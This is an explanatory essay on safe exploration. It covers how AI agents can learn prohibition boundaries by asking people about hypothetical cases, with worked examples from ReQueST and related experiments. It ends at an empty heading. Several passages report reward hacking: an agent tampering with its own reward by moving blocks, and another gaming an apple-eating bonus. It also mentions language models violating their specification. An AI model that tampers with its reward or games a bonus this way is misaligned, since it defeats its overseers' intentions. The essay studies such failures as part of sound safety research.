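# Asking people about hypothetical cases to learn what an AI agent must not do

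## Why ask about a dangerous act instead of trying it?

An AI agent is a program, sometimes with a robot's body, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A prohibition boundary separates the actions that the people responsible for the agent accept from those they forbid. The agent can find this boundary by taking a forbidden action and seeing what follows, or by describing the action to a person and asking about it. A question about a situation or act that has not happened is a hypothetical query. Research on such queries is part of safe exploration, which studies how an agent can learn in an unfamiliar environment without doing serious harm.

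Suppose a household robot helps an elderly woman who lives alone. Its makers taught it about dishes, laundry and stairs, but nobody taught it about medicines. One evening it finds a white tablet on her bedside table. She may have forgotten today's dose and need the tablet. Or she may have already taken today's dose and left this tablet out for tomorrow, in which case taking it tonight would harm her. The robot could bring her the tablet with a glass of water, throw it away, or leave it where it is.

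### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is the standard account of how an agent improves through experience. The agent observes a situation (a "state"), takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy to increase its reward over time. Because the agent starts out ignorant, it has to explore, and many algorithms steer it towards states it has rarely visited.

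The guarantees behind those algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Informally, every mistake can eventually be undone. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) identifies this assumption as the weak point. It fails for most physical systems; a model helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot fly itself back to the launch pad. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent that learns only from its own experience must drive a car off a cliff to learn not to.

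An irreversible error is a mistake that no later good conduct can make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory rules such errors out, either by assuming that no action has permanent effects or by resetting the agent after each episode. A laboratory can supply resets, but a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that the laboratory never staged, and those can't be reset.

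*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent sure to end up acting optimally in every environment a computer could simulate will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it has lost even the ability to destroy itself, unless the real environment gives it near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent must keep trying every course of action. If it stopped trying one after finitely many attempts, it would fail to act optimally in some computable environment where one more attempt unlocks maximal reward forever. If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

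No household robot needs to meet that standard of optimality, and an agent can decline to explore, but it then misses opportunities. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be giving up something enormous.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it has seen.

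Suppose the good branch ("Heaven") gives a reward of 1 at every step and the bad one ("Hell") gives 0, over *T* steps. The agent's regret is the gap between its total reward and that of a reference that chooses correctly. If the agent takes action A with probability *p*, its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*T* when A leads to Heaven and *pT* when A leads to Hell. Whatever *p* is, at least one of these is *T*/2 or more. Tossing a coin therefore gives the best worst-case result, and even then the agent loses half of the available reward in expectation, however long it runs. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent has no data before the choice and no further decisions to make after it.

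The choice between bringing the woman the tablet and binning it has roughly this structure. If she missed her dose, bringing it is right and binning it may be a disaster. If she has already taken her dose, the reverse is true.

One answer is that the robot should do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied this option in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In their model, an agent sees a series of inputs and each time either commits to its usual policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. The reward for committing can fall by at most *L* per unit of distance from familiar inputs. They proved that caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on the first round, however unfamiliar the input, can have infinite expected regret when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

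They also proved that caution is not enough. Suppose every input is at distance *T* from the familiar, and there are two equally likely worlds. Committing always earns a reward of 1 in the first world and 1 − *LT* in the second. An agent that never commits loses *T* in the first world, or *T*/2 on average across the two. An agent that commits even once loses *LT* − 1 in the second world, or (*LT* − 1)/2 on average. Both losses grow linearly with *T*. An agent that abstains also learns nothing, because it never sees what reward committing would have earned.

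The agent in the model also has a guarantee that abstaining is safe, which the robot lacks. If the woman forgot to take a heart drug, leaving the tablet on the table is harmful.

### Ways to learn a limit without crossing it

The agent has to get some information from outside its own trials, and the most direct source is a rule written in advance. If the robot's makers had listed what it may do with tablets, there would be nothing to discover. But somebody must be able to write the rule down. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on robot control, builds on a method that converts any command into a safe one. The method requires the constraints as formulas, along with their derivatives, and knowledge of how the system moves. That suits an arm that must stay clear of a table, but it is hard to imagine the formula for meddling with someone's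 medication.

Demonstrations by careful people avoid the formula, but they assume that these people's conduct reveals the limit, and often it doesn't. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) pointed out that demonstrations are positive examples, because showing a robot what not to do is unnatural. A daughter who visits every Sunday and never touches the tablets might be respecting a boundary, or she might have had no reason to touch them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats it as a basic limitation that a robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether a person who seems indifferent to some feature of the task really is.

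A third approach starts from conduct known to be safe and works outward, as a novice helicopter pilot lifts off a few centimetres and sets the machine down again. Moldovan and Abbeel formalised this by requiring that, whenever the agent is called home, it can get back with at least a chosen probability. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version, SOOPER, in which the agent has a cautious backup policy. At each step the agent adds the harm it has already caused to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it took the next step and then switched to the backup. While the sum stays under a fixed budget, it follows its new, more ambitious policy; otherwise it uses the backup. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this keeps the agent within budget throughout learning. The proof assumes that the backup policy is safe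 under every hypothesis the agent considers about its environment, and that the environment changes smoothly, at known rates. The method also takes as given a cost function, a formula that scores how harmful each act is.

Asking needs none of this, but it has its own requirements. Someone who can judge the case from a description must be available, and the agent must notice that it has a question. Liaw and Plaut doubt that there will be enough people to ask as the number of deployed systems grows. Asking can provide a judgement about what is off limits, which the other methods assume they already have or leave people to show by example.

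### What would happen, and whether it would be acceptable

The question "Is this dangerous?" combines two unknowns: what would happen if the robot brought the tablet, and whether the responsible people accept that outcome or the act itself.

A robot can know what an act will cause without knowing whether the act is allowed, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the woman has refused her tablet and the robot considers crushing it into her soup. It might correctly predict that she will eat the soup and get the right dose, but no knowledge of pharmacology can settle whether it is allowed to do this. Knowing that it could undo the act would not settle the question either, because an unsafe state, in the sense used here, is a situation the agent must not enter whether or not it could recover from it. For example, a robot must not read the label on a visitor's pill box to the whole room, even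 though it can put the box back afterwards.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a case in which the probability of every outcome is known. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some in her house, which he has no permission to enter. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, and his own delivery is two hours away, so his chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin at once, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. Taking it raises Hal's chance of living to 75% and lowers expected deaths from 0.84 to 0.5, but it gives Carla a 25% chance of dying. A reader who knows all these numbers can still judge that Hal would not be justified, because the risk was not his to put on Carla. *The Epistemology of Technological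 Risk* makes the general point that two risks of the same size may not be equally acceptable, since it matters who bears the danger and who benefits.

Designers of AI systems have begun to separate predicting what an action will do from judging the result. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with a world model, which describes how the environment behaves, and a separate safety specification, which states the property people want the system to have. Rahtz and colleagues trained a dynamics model to predict what follows from an action and, separately, a reward model to score situations as people had scored them. Making the dynamics model more accurate does not correct errors in the reward model. Yu (2026) surveyed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety.

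The woman and her family are often the authority on what they accept, with no further fact for the robot to check their answer against. Their knowledge of what would happen is less dependable. She may have no idea what two tablets would do to her, while a pharmacist knows. Cohen and colleagues warned that a human supervisor may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and then fail to recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. A "yes" from such a person means only that the outcome they imagined would be fine. When the robot can predict the outcome better than the person it is asking, it should include its prediction in the question.

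### The forms a question can take

The simplest approach is to describe a case and ask for a label, such as acceptable or unacceptable. In robotics, this used to defeat the purpose of asking, because the robot acted first. Cakmak and Thomaz described robots that would perform a motion and then ask whether they had done it correctly. They also noted that a person can instead describe a hypothetical scenario in words and request a label for it. A simulator can show such scenarios in pictures. Using a method called ReQueST, Rahtz and colleagues showed people short clips of imagined trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and had them draw a curve for how good or bad each moment was.

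The agent can also show someone two outcomes and ask which is better. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) reported in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that people find comparisons much easier than giving demonstrations, but that comparisons provide far less information. Comparisons can also miss a prohibition, because someone who prefers throwing the tablet away to crushing it into the soup may forbid both.

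An agent asks permission for an act it is about to take. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari video games for four hours and block dangerous moves, then trained a second program to imitate the blocking. This prevented every catastrophe when the dangers were simple, but they calculated that harder games would require an infeasible amount of human labour. Permission also comes late, when the agent is already at the bedside with the tablet in its hand.

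Finally, the agent can ask a person to show it the right action. Learning theorists call that person a mentor, and most theorems about agents that ask assume this kind of answer. Working robots use a similar method, in which an operator takes the controls when things go wrong. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most such systems still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and correct it. From a demonstration, the agent learns what to do in that situation, but not whether the alternatives were forbidden or merely worse.

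People learning a task mostly ask about its features, rather than whether a particular action is right. Cakmak and Thomaz gave 12 volunteers four unfamiliar tasks to learn from video and recorded about 40 questions from each. About 82% of the questions were about a feature of the task, such as whether it matters which hand they use or whether they can use other colours. Only 14% asked for a verdict on an action, and 4% asked for a demonstration. The robot might learn more about medicines by asking "Does it matter whose name is on the box?" than by getting a dozen verdicts on single tablets.

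Any of these forms can look forward or back, and the choice can affect the answers. A hypothetical query asks about a possible future, such as whether it would be acceptable to bring her the tablet. A counterfactual query asks what would have been the case, or what a person would have said, if things had gone differently, such as whether it would have been acceptable to bring it last night. *That was close!*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, tests how much the answers differ. Participants saw a player who had ten steps to reach a star by one of two paths, with doors that opened and closed at random. Fifty people judged beforehand whether the player would win on a given path. Another fifty watched the whole game and judged whether the player would have won on the path not taken. Where both paths had a door, the forecasts clustered around the middle of the scale, while the people looking back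 were confident in almost every case because they had seen what the doors did.

The experiment was about winning, not acceptability, so applying it to prohibitions takes a small inference. Suppose the daughter telephones in the morning and mentions that her mother had already taken her dose. The answer to "Would it have been all right to bring the tablet?" will then be a firm no, partly because of the call. A robot that stored that answer as a judgment about bringing tablets would be learning from a fact it could not have known at the bedside.

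## How can a machine invent a dangerous situation to ask about?

If the household robot's makers wrote a list of dangerous situations to ask about, it would contain only the dangers they had already thought of. Everyday life also supplies cases, but a person's answers about them often don't show which of several possible rules that person holds.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it onto another. Suppose an agent has only seen cases where one track is empty, or where fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. A person who wants as few deaths as possible and a person who refuses to steer a tram into anyone will agree in all of these cases. They disagree only when more people stand on the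 current track and at least one stands on the other. The agent could therefore learn which rule someone holds by asking about this rare case, but not by collecting more data from the common ones.

ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") composes hypothetical cases automatically. It learns a simulator, searches it for trajectories worth asking a person about, and trains a reward model on the person's answers, all before the agent starts work.

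### Building the simulator and the reward model

To gather data for the simulator, the agent acts at random in a training environment, with no person involved. ReQueST uses the recordings to train a model that gives a probability to any trajectory τ:

*p*(τ) ∝ *p*(s₀) × *p*(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × *p*(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the first action, and *T* is the number of steps. The first factor measures how plausible the starting state is. The others come from the dynamics model and measure how plausibly each state follows from the previous state and action. When the states are images, another network compresses each one into a short list of numbers and can turn the list back into an image. Searching over these lists takes less computation than searching over pixels and produces more realistic images.

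Next, ReQueST composes a trajectory and shows it to the person, who labels every step good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks with different random starting weights learn to predict the labels. The reward model averages their probabilities, multiplies the probability of each label by a fixed number of points, and adds up the results. ReQueST then composes new trajectories using the updated networks, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Some trajectories show what the reward model currently rates best and worst, so the person can spot its mistakes before any agent acts on them.

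The points determine how much danger the agent will tolerate, because an "unsafe" label lowers a step's score but doesn't rule the step out. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set the points at 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. In a driving game they chose 10, 0 and −1, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. Suppose a step has probability *q* of being unsafe and is otherwise good. Its expected score is 1 − 11*q* in the navigation task and 10 − 11*q* in the game. The agent will therefore prefer this step to a neutral one as long as the chance of harm is below about 9% in the navigation task and 91% in the game.

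Finally, the agent plans with both models. It uses the dynamics model to simulate sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the highest total predicted reward, takes its first action, and plans again.

### Searching for a useful question

Ideally, ReQueST would choose the question with the highest value of information, meaning the one whose answer would most improve the agent's performance in its eventual job. Calculating this is infeasible, because it involves averaging over all the trajectories that an agent retrained on the answer might follow. Reddy and colleagues also assume that nobody knows in advance what situations the agent will face once deployed. They therefore use acquisition functions, which are simpler formulas for scoring how useful a possible question would be. ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

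*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

*J*(τ) is the acquisition function's score for the trajectory, and *p*(τ) is the simulator's probability for it. The logarithm is very negative for implausible trajectories, so the second term penalises them. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets the size of this penalty. The search starts from some trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises the total. In each round, ReQueST runs the search four times, with a different *J* each time.

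One version of *J* measures disagreement among the four networks. At each step, it measures how far each network's probabilities are from the average of all four, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then averages the results over networks and steps. Suppose there are only two networks, and a clip shows the robot bringing the woman her tablet. If one network gives "unsafe" a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%, with the rest on "neutral", the average is 50% and each network has a divergence of about 0.37. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the divergence is zero. The search therefore favours cases where the networks' predictions differ over cases where their predictions are equally uncertain. This is meant to find cases where the labels so far leave the right answer open.

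Disagreement misses errors that all the networks share. A second version of *J* adds up the predicted reward, so the search creates the behaviour that the reward model rates highest. If the person then labels that behaviour neutral or unsafe, they have found a case that the model overrates. An agent could otherwise exploit the error to score well without doing what the person wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the person training the robot had so far always favoured clips of the woman swallowing a tablet, the top-rated clip might show her swallowing every tablet in the house.

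A third version does the reverse and searches for clips with the lowest predicted reward. Ordinary behaviour produces few unsafe states, so a reward model may be trained on too few examples to recognise them. These clips supply more examples and let the person check whether the model correctly identifies unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues do not regard this version as an approximation to the value of information, but they kept it because it helped in practice.

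The fourth version rewards novelty, measured as the distance between the states in a new trajectory and those the person has already labelled. It ignores predicted reward. It is most useful in early rounds, when disagreement among the networks is not yet a reliable sign of what they have not learned.

Researchers now also use disagreement to find gaps in written rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares how several language models respond to difficult requests, and uses high disagreement to find places where a developer's specification contradicts itself or is open to interpretation. It also describes a scenario that a search for disagreement alone would have missed, because OpenAI's models behaved consistently while violating several principles of the company's specification.

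### The navigation experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. They simulated the users with a program that labelled trajectories according to a reward function fixed in advance. They compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected labels only on real behaviour in the training environment. In one baseline the agent pursued whatever the current reward model rated highest, and in the other it acted at random.

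In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, at (0, 0). In the test it starts in the upper right corner, at (1, 1), and must get around the trap to reach the goal.

ReQueST's reward model learned to classify 100% of the unsafe states correctly, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baselines learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers' summary, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), shows ReQueST's success rate staying between about 0.6 and 0.8 with a crash rate near zero, so in a sizeable share of runs the agent avoided the trap but did not reach the goal.

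The questions changed as the reward model improved. It began with a few imperfect demonstrations in which the agent travelled up and to the right until it reached the goal. The model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be better, so the first clips with the highest predicted reward were in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error. After a few more rounds, the disagreement questions gathered around the edges of the goal and the trap, which are the places to ask about when an agent is trying to learn a prohibition boundary.

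The comparison favored ReQueST by design, however. The baselines started next to the goal and had little reason to go near the trap, so they could almost never ask about it. ReQueST could ask about any point in the square. When Reddy and colleagues replaced its search with random positions from across the map, the reward model still learned, but more slowly. The ability to ask about places the agent had never been probably accounts for most of the difference in safety, and the four acquisition functions mainly reduced the number of questions needed.

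ReQueST's advantage also depended on the change of starting point. When the researchers evaluated the reward models in the original training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse. Labels on real behaviour are more useful when the agent will face situations similar to those where the behaviour was recorded.

### Digits and driving

The digit task involved no sequence of actions, so it tested only the choice of questions. The baseline could ask only about images of the handwritten digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST composed images using only the disagreement and novelty searches, and asked which digit they showed. It did far better than the baseline, but its image generator had been trained on all ten digits, so it could produce the digits in the test.

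Car Racing is a top-down video game in which the car should cover as much new road as possible and stay off the grass. The training and test conditions were the same, and ReQueST had to learn its simulator from images. Each question was a clip of 50 steps. In Leike and Reddy's published results, the ReQueST agent's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the baselines' questions, which were repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road. ReQueST also clearly beat random sampling from the same simulator, so the choice of questions mattered more here than in navigation.

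The researchers also removed each acquisition function in turn. The table shows what each search produced and where its removal did the most damage.

| Search for | Questions in navigation, after a few rounds | Clip in Car Racing | Where removing it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Edges of the goal and trap | Car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Digits and navigation |
| Highest predicted reward | Inside the goal | Car follows the road and takes a turn | No clear case |
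| Lowest predicted reward | Inside the trap | Car leaves the road as fast as it can | Car Racing, more than any other search |
| Novelty | Corners of the map | Car stands still | Digits, but only early on |

The stationary car was novel because the earlier clips mostly showed cars in motion. In the digit task, removing the novelty search eventually improved the results, because the search kept producing images that were far from the labelled ones according to its formula but looked like the same few digits.

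### Realistic questions and informative ones

A machine can learn more from an unusual question than from an ordinary one, but the person has to understand it. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe how Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits by letting an algorithm compose images and ask people what each one showed. The algorithm typically asked about something like a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed.

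ReQueST uses the number λ to guard against such questions. When λ is 0, the search can produce a sequence of states that no action would connect, such as a car jumping across the map. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues label λ = ∞, the search chooses the actions and the dynamics model fills in every later state.

The best value of λ varied by task. An intermediate value worked best for digits. In navigation, the researchers tried only the two extremes, and the agent needed λ = 0 to learn the task. They had designed the task as a check in which λ = 0 should win. At that setting, each question was in effect a point on the map, even if the agent couldn't reach it in one move. In Car Racing, λ = ∞ worked best. With finite values, even high ones, the search produced incomprehensible clips. The researchers also had to start each clip from a real recorded state. Their explanation is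 that unrealistic questions work better when test conditions differ from training conditions, while realistic ones work better when the two are similar and strange clips are hard to judge.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments used simulated users, so they provide little evidence about whether people could have answered the most informative questions. In the digit task, the "user" was a program that compared each new image with labelled ones and gave it the label of the closest match. It would label a blur between a 5 and a 7 just as it would label a clear 5.

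Real people do reject some questions. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), two people compared pairs of simulated Car Racing clips. Both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, for reasons including ambiguous driving and visual errors made by the simulator ("hallucinations").

### The cost of composing a question

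Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran ReQueST in Car Racing with a real user instead of the simulated one. Their computer took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compose each 50-step clip. The best reward model needed 75 clips, so the person would have spent about four hours waiting, on top of roughly 100 minutes of labelling. The wait would be shorter on a faster computer but might be longer in a more complex environment.

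They replaced the search with a person, who drove the car in the simulator and occasionally went off the road on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each provided enough clips. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's, scoring 25.6 for diversity against 14.4. Agents trained on them also earned higher rewards on average, though the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.06). They left the road about as often as agents trained on ReQueST's clips.

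A person driving around will mostly produce the dangers that occur to them, which is also the problem with the makers' list. Kazantzidis and colleagues found a few regions that ReQueST's clips covered and the person's did not. They suggest these were probably rare situations the agent need not prioritise. That seems reasonable for performance, but a rare situation can still be catastrophic. They also propose a combination that would suit safety better, in which the person drives first and a few rounds of automatic search follow to cover whatever the person missed.

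In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) generated questions automatically from simulations that their planner had to run anyway. The planner starts with a broad range of simulated action sequences and narrows them down over several rounds. They saved sequences from every round, including the poor ones, and asked people to compare pairs of them, so people didn't have to label every step.

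### Where the simulator's knowledge of danger comes from

ReQueST learns which states are unsafe without visiting them during the questioning. But building its simulator takes data, and an agent that gathers this data by exploring at random may enter the states that the questions were supposed to keep it out of. For example, a robot that handles medicines at random to gather data could poison someone before it asks its first question.

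The navigation result avoids this problem only because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the program by hand, so no exploration was needed. With λ = 0, ReQueST also ignored how realistic the trajectories were when it chose questions. In Car Racing, ReQueST learned its simulator from data collected through exploration. The navigation experiment, which had the perfect safety record, therefore did not test safety with a learned simulator.

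Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may enter unsafe states, but reply that the same simulator can be used to train reward models for any number of later tasks. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about the amount of data a simulator needs, since one simulator can serve many users with different preferences. If exploration causes *k* accidents and the simulator is used for *n* tasks, there are *k*/*n* accidents per task, which falls as *n* grows. This is a good argument when an accident means a dented bumper, but much weaker when the harm is irreversible, because reusing the simulator can't undo a death.

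Reddy and colleagues also suggest training the simulator on safe demonstrations by experts and on records of past failures. Rahtz and colleagues later trained theirs on demonstrations by people who explored thoroughly while avoiding the unsafe areas. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including some failures, from old records or from staged accidents with low stakes, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

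Those failures are useful because a simulator trained without them can show a dangerous action ending safely. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a simulator of a small car on data that never showed the car entering one of two dangerous regions. When they simulated the car driving into that region, it teleported to a safe spot. Someone who watched such a clip might well honestly label it good, even though the events in it would never happen.

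Seo and colleagues address this by measuring how uncertain the simulator is and treating highly uncertain predictions as dangerous. In a simple driving task, this correctly identified a dangerous region that was absent from the training data. It worked less well in a harder task, where a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a safety system, the arm failed in 41% of attempts. A system trained only on successes, which treated everything unfamiliar as a potential failure, reduced this to 28%. A system trained on both successes and failures, but without a measure of uncertainty, reduced it to 30%. Adding the uncertainty measure to that system reduced it to 20%. Training on failures and being cautious about the unfamiliar each seem to prevent some failures that the other does not.

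Besides high uncertainty, another warning sign is a mismatch between what the simulator predicts and what the robot then observes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the two and making the safety system more cautious when they diverge. The robot must already be acting for this comparison to work, so it is better suited to protecting a deployed robot than to checking a question before it is asked.

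### Asking people to correct the simulator

People can often see that a simulation is wrong, but asking them whether its outcome is good may not reveal this. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one simulated path reaches the exit in three steps by passing through a wall, while another goes around and takes seven. Someone asked which path does the task better may choose the shortcut and so reinforce the simulator's error, but if asked which path is more physically realistic, they will probably reject the shortcut.

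The researchers used answers to the question about realism to retrain the simulator, and concentrated the questions where it was most uncertain. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A simulator that started from nothing needed around a million answers to match what one could learn from 1,000 recorded moves. A program that knew the true rules of each environment supplied the answers, so we don't know how well people would do. Most adults can tell that a robot has walked through a wall, but far fewer could tell that a simulation shows the wrong effect of a double dose of a drug.

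Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the simulator as it is and make the agent allow for the simulator's errors. Their method composes questions about behaviour that might turn out to be very good, but when it chooses how the agent will finally act, it subtracts penalties for uncertainty about the reward and about the simulator. They also analysed a simpler method that asks about recorded trajectories, and proved that, with high probability, the agent falls short of the best possible policy by no more than the sum of two terms. Asking the person more questions reduces only the first term, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The second shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of recorded steps, and is larger when the recordings miss situations that the best policy would encounter.

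## Does it work with real people and a richer world?

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in simple two-dimensional worlds, using a program in place of the person. Rahtz and colleagues, at DeepMind and OpenAI, then tested it in a three-dimensional world with paid contractors, who supplied the recordings for the simulator and the judgements for the reward model.

### Collecting apples beside a cliff

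The agent moves around a small arena, which it sees as low-resolution first-person video. Two apples lie in the open and a third sits behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps, which take about 15 seconds.

The researchers built two dangerous versions of this arena. In the cliff-edge version, they removed the walls, so the agent can fall off, which ends the episode. The dangerous-blocks version models an agent that can tamper with its own reward. Two red blocks stand in the arena, and the distance between them determines the reward that a standard agent receives. The environment sends a reward of *r* by moving one block *r* metres further away. An agent can change its own reward by bumping into a block, so touching either block counts as unsafe.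 Each version came in three sizes. The danger was easier to avoid in larger arenas because the edge or the blocks were further from the apples.

Twenty contractors produced 15,000 recordings for the simulator by steering through the arena for eight hours each. They had to explore safely rather than just collect apples.

### Drawing a reward

Each question was a 50-step clip from the simulator. The contractor answered it with a reward sketch, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They drew the curve by moving the mouse along a timeline, which also played the clip. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robots, describes the original form of this method, in which the curve runs from 0 to 1 and records progress towards a goal. Rahtz and colleagues let the curve go below zero to cover danger.

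Contractors used a scale from −10 to 10. They drew 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 when one was far away, 5 when it was close, and 10 only when the agent had almost reached it. As soon as the agent got too close to the edge or a block, they had to draw −10, even if an apple was also near. They could not draw anything between −10 and 0, so they could only rate the agent as far enough from danger or too close to it.

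One contractor took eight hours to sketch 500 clips of random behaviour. After training a first reward model on these sketches, ReQueST searched for clips that the model rated especially high or low. Sketching 200 of those took another two hours.

The researchers had already decided where the boundary was and instructed the contractors to apply it. The study therefore tests whether people can spot a known danger in a simulated clip and whether an agent can learn from their answers. It does not test whether clips can reveal a limit that nobody has written down, which is what the household robot needs.

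Contractors also had to draw 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow, just as they did for a harmless view of a wall. In other settings, a simulator may be blurriest near dangers, because careful people record little data there. The reward model would then learn that some dangerous states are neutral.

### Falls, apples and blocks

For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning agent by trial and error in the arena itself. In the cliff-edge version, it gained 1 point per apple and lost 1 per fall. Even in the best case, it fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. Penalties of 5 or 10 points prevented it from learning the task.

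Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. All of them were mistakes contractors made while recording, and Rahtz and colleagues say they had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes. They expect that rewarding contractors for care could bring the number close to zero. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes.

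The count of training accidents, however, omits any falls that happened while the researchers were choosing the reward model's settings. They chose these settings by running agents in the arena and seeing how well the agents did, because none of their checks on the reward model predicted performance well. They acknowledge that nobody could tune a system this way in the real world.

Kazantzidis and colleagues' count for Car Racing has a similar gap. They report that agents that learned inside the simulator took no unsafe steps in training, while a standard agent took roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. But they built the simulator from 600 drives in the original game, including some in which they took unsafe actions on purpose, and their count only covers what happened after those drives.

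In the dangerous-blocks version, the standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could. This gave it a high reward for the rest of the episode that far outweighed any reward from apples, so it barely performed the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it broke the safety rule more often than in the cliff-edge version because the blocks are hard to avoid in a small arena.

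The comparison was uneven because the standard agent got its reward through the blocks and received no penalty for touching them. The ReQueST agent got its reward from a model of the sketches, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. So part of its advantage came from a reward it couldn't tamper with, rather than from asking about danger.

### What the agent needed to see

The simulator's training data included some unsafe events because of the contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the whole process without the recordings of those events, training a new simulator and collecting new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before.

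This result differs from that of Seo and colleagues, whose simulated car teleported to safety because its simulator had not been trained on the dangerous region. The sketching rule probably explains the difference. Contractors drew −10 when the agent came near the edge, so the simulator only had to depict the approach correctly, not the fall.

The researchers also tried replacing the sketches with the original labels of good, neutral and unsafe. The agent trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from. A sketch also rewards getting closer to an apple, which happens much more often than eating one.

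Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. The simulator was the more serious constraint, because apples flickered in and out of existence and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The researchers estimate that adding recordings would help up to about 100,000, but even a simulator trained on that many had these faults. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for each 15-second episode.

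The researchers wrote part of the reward by hand. A curve based on distance would lead the agent to stand next to an apple forever, so they added a bonus for eating it. The bonus triggered when the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped, which was supposed to mean that the apple had vanished. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

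### Coming close to danger, and recognising it

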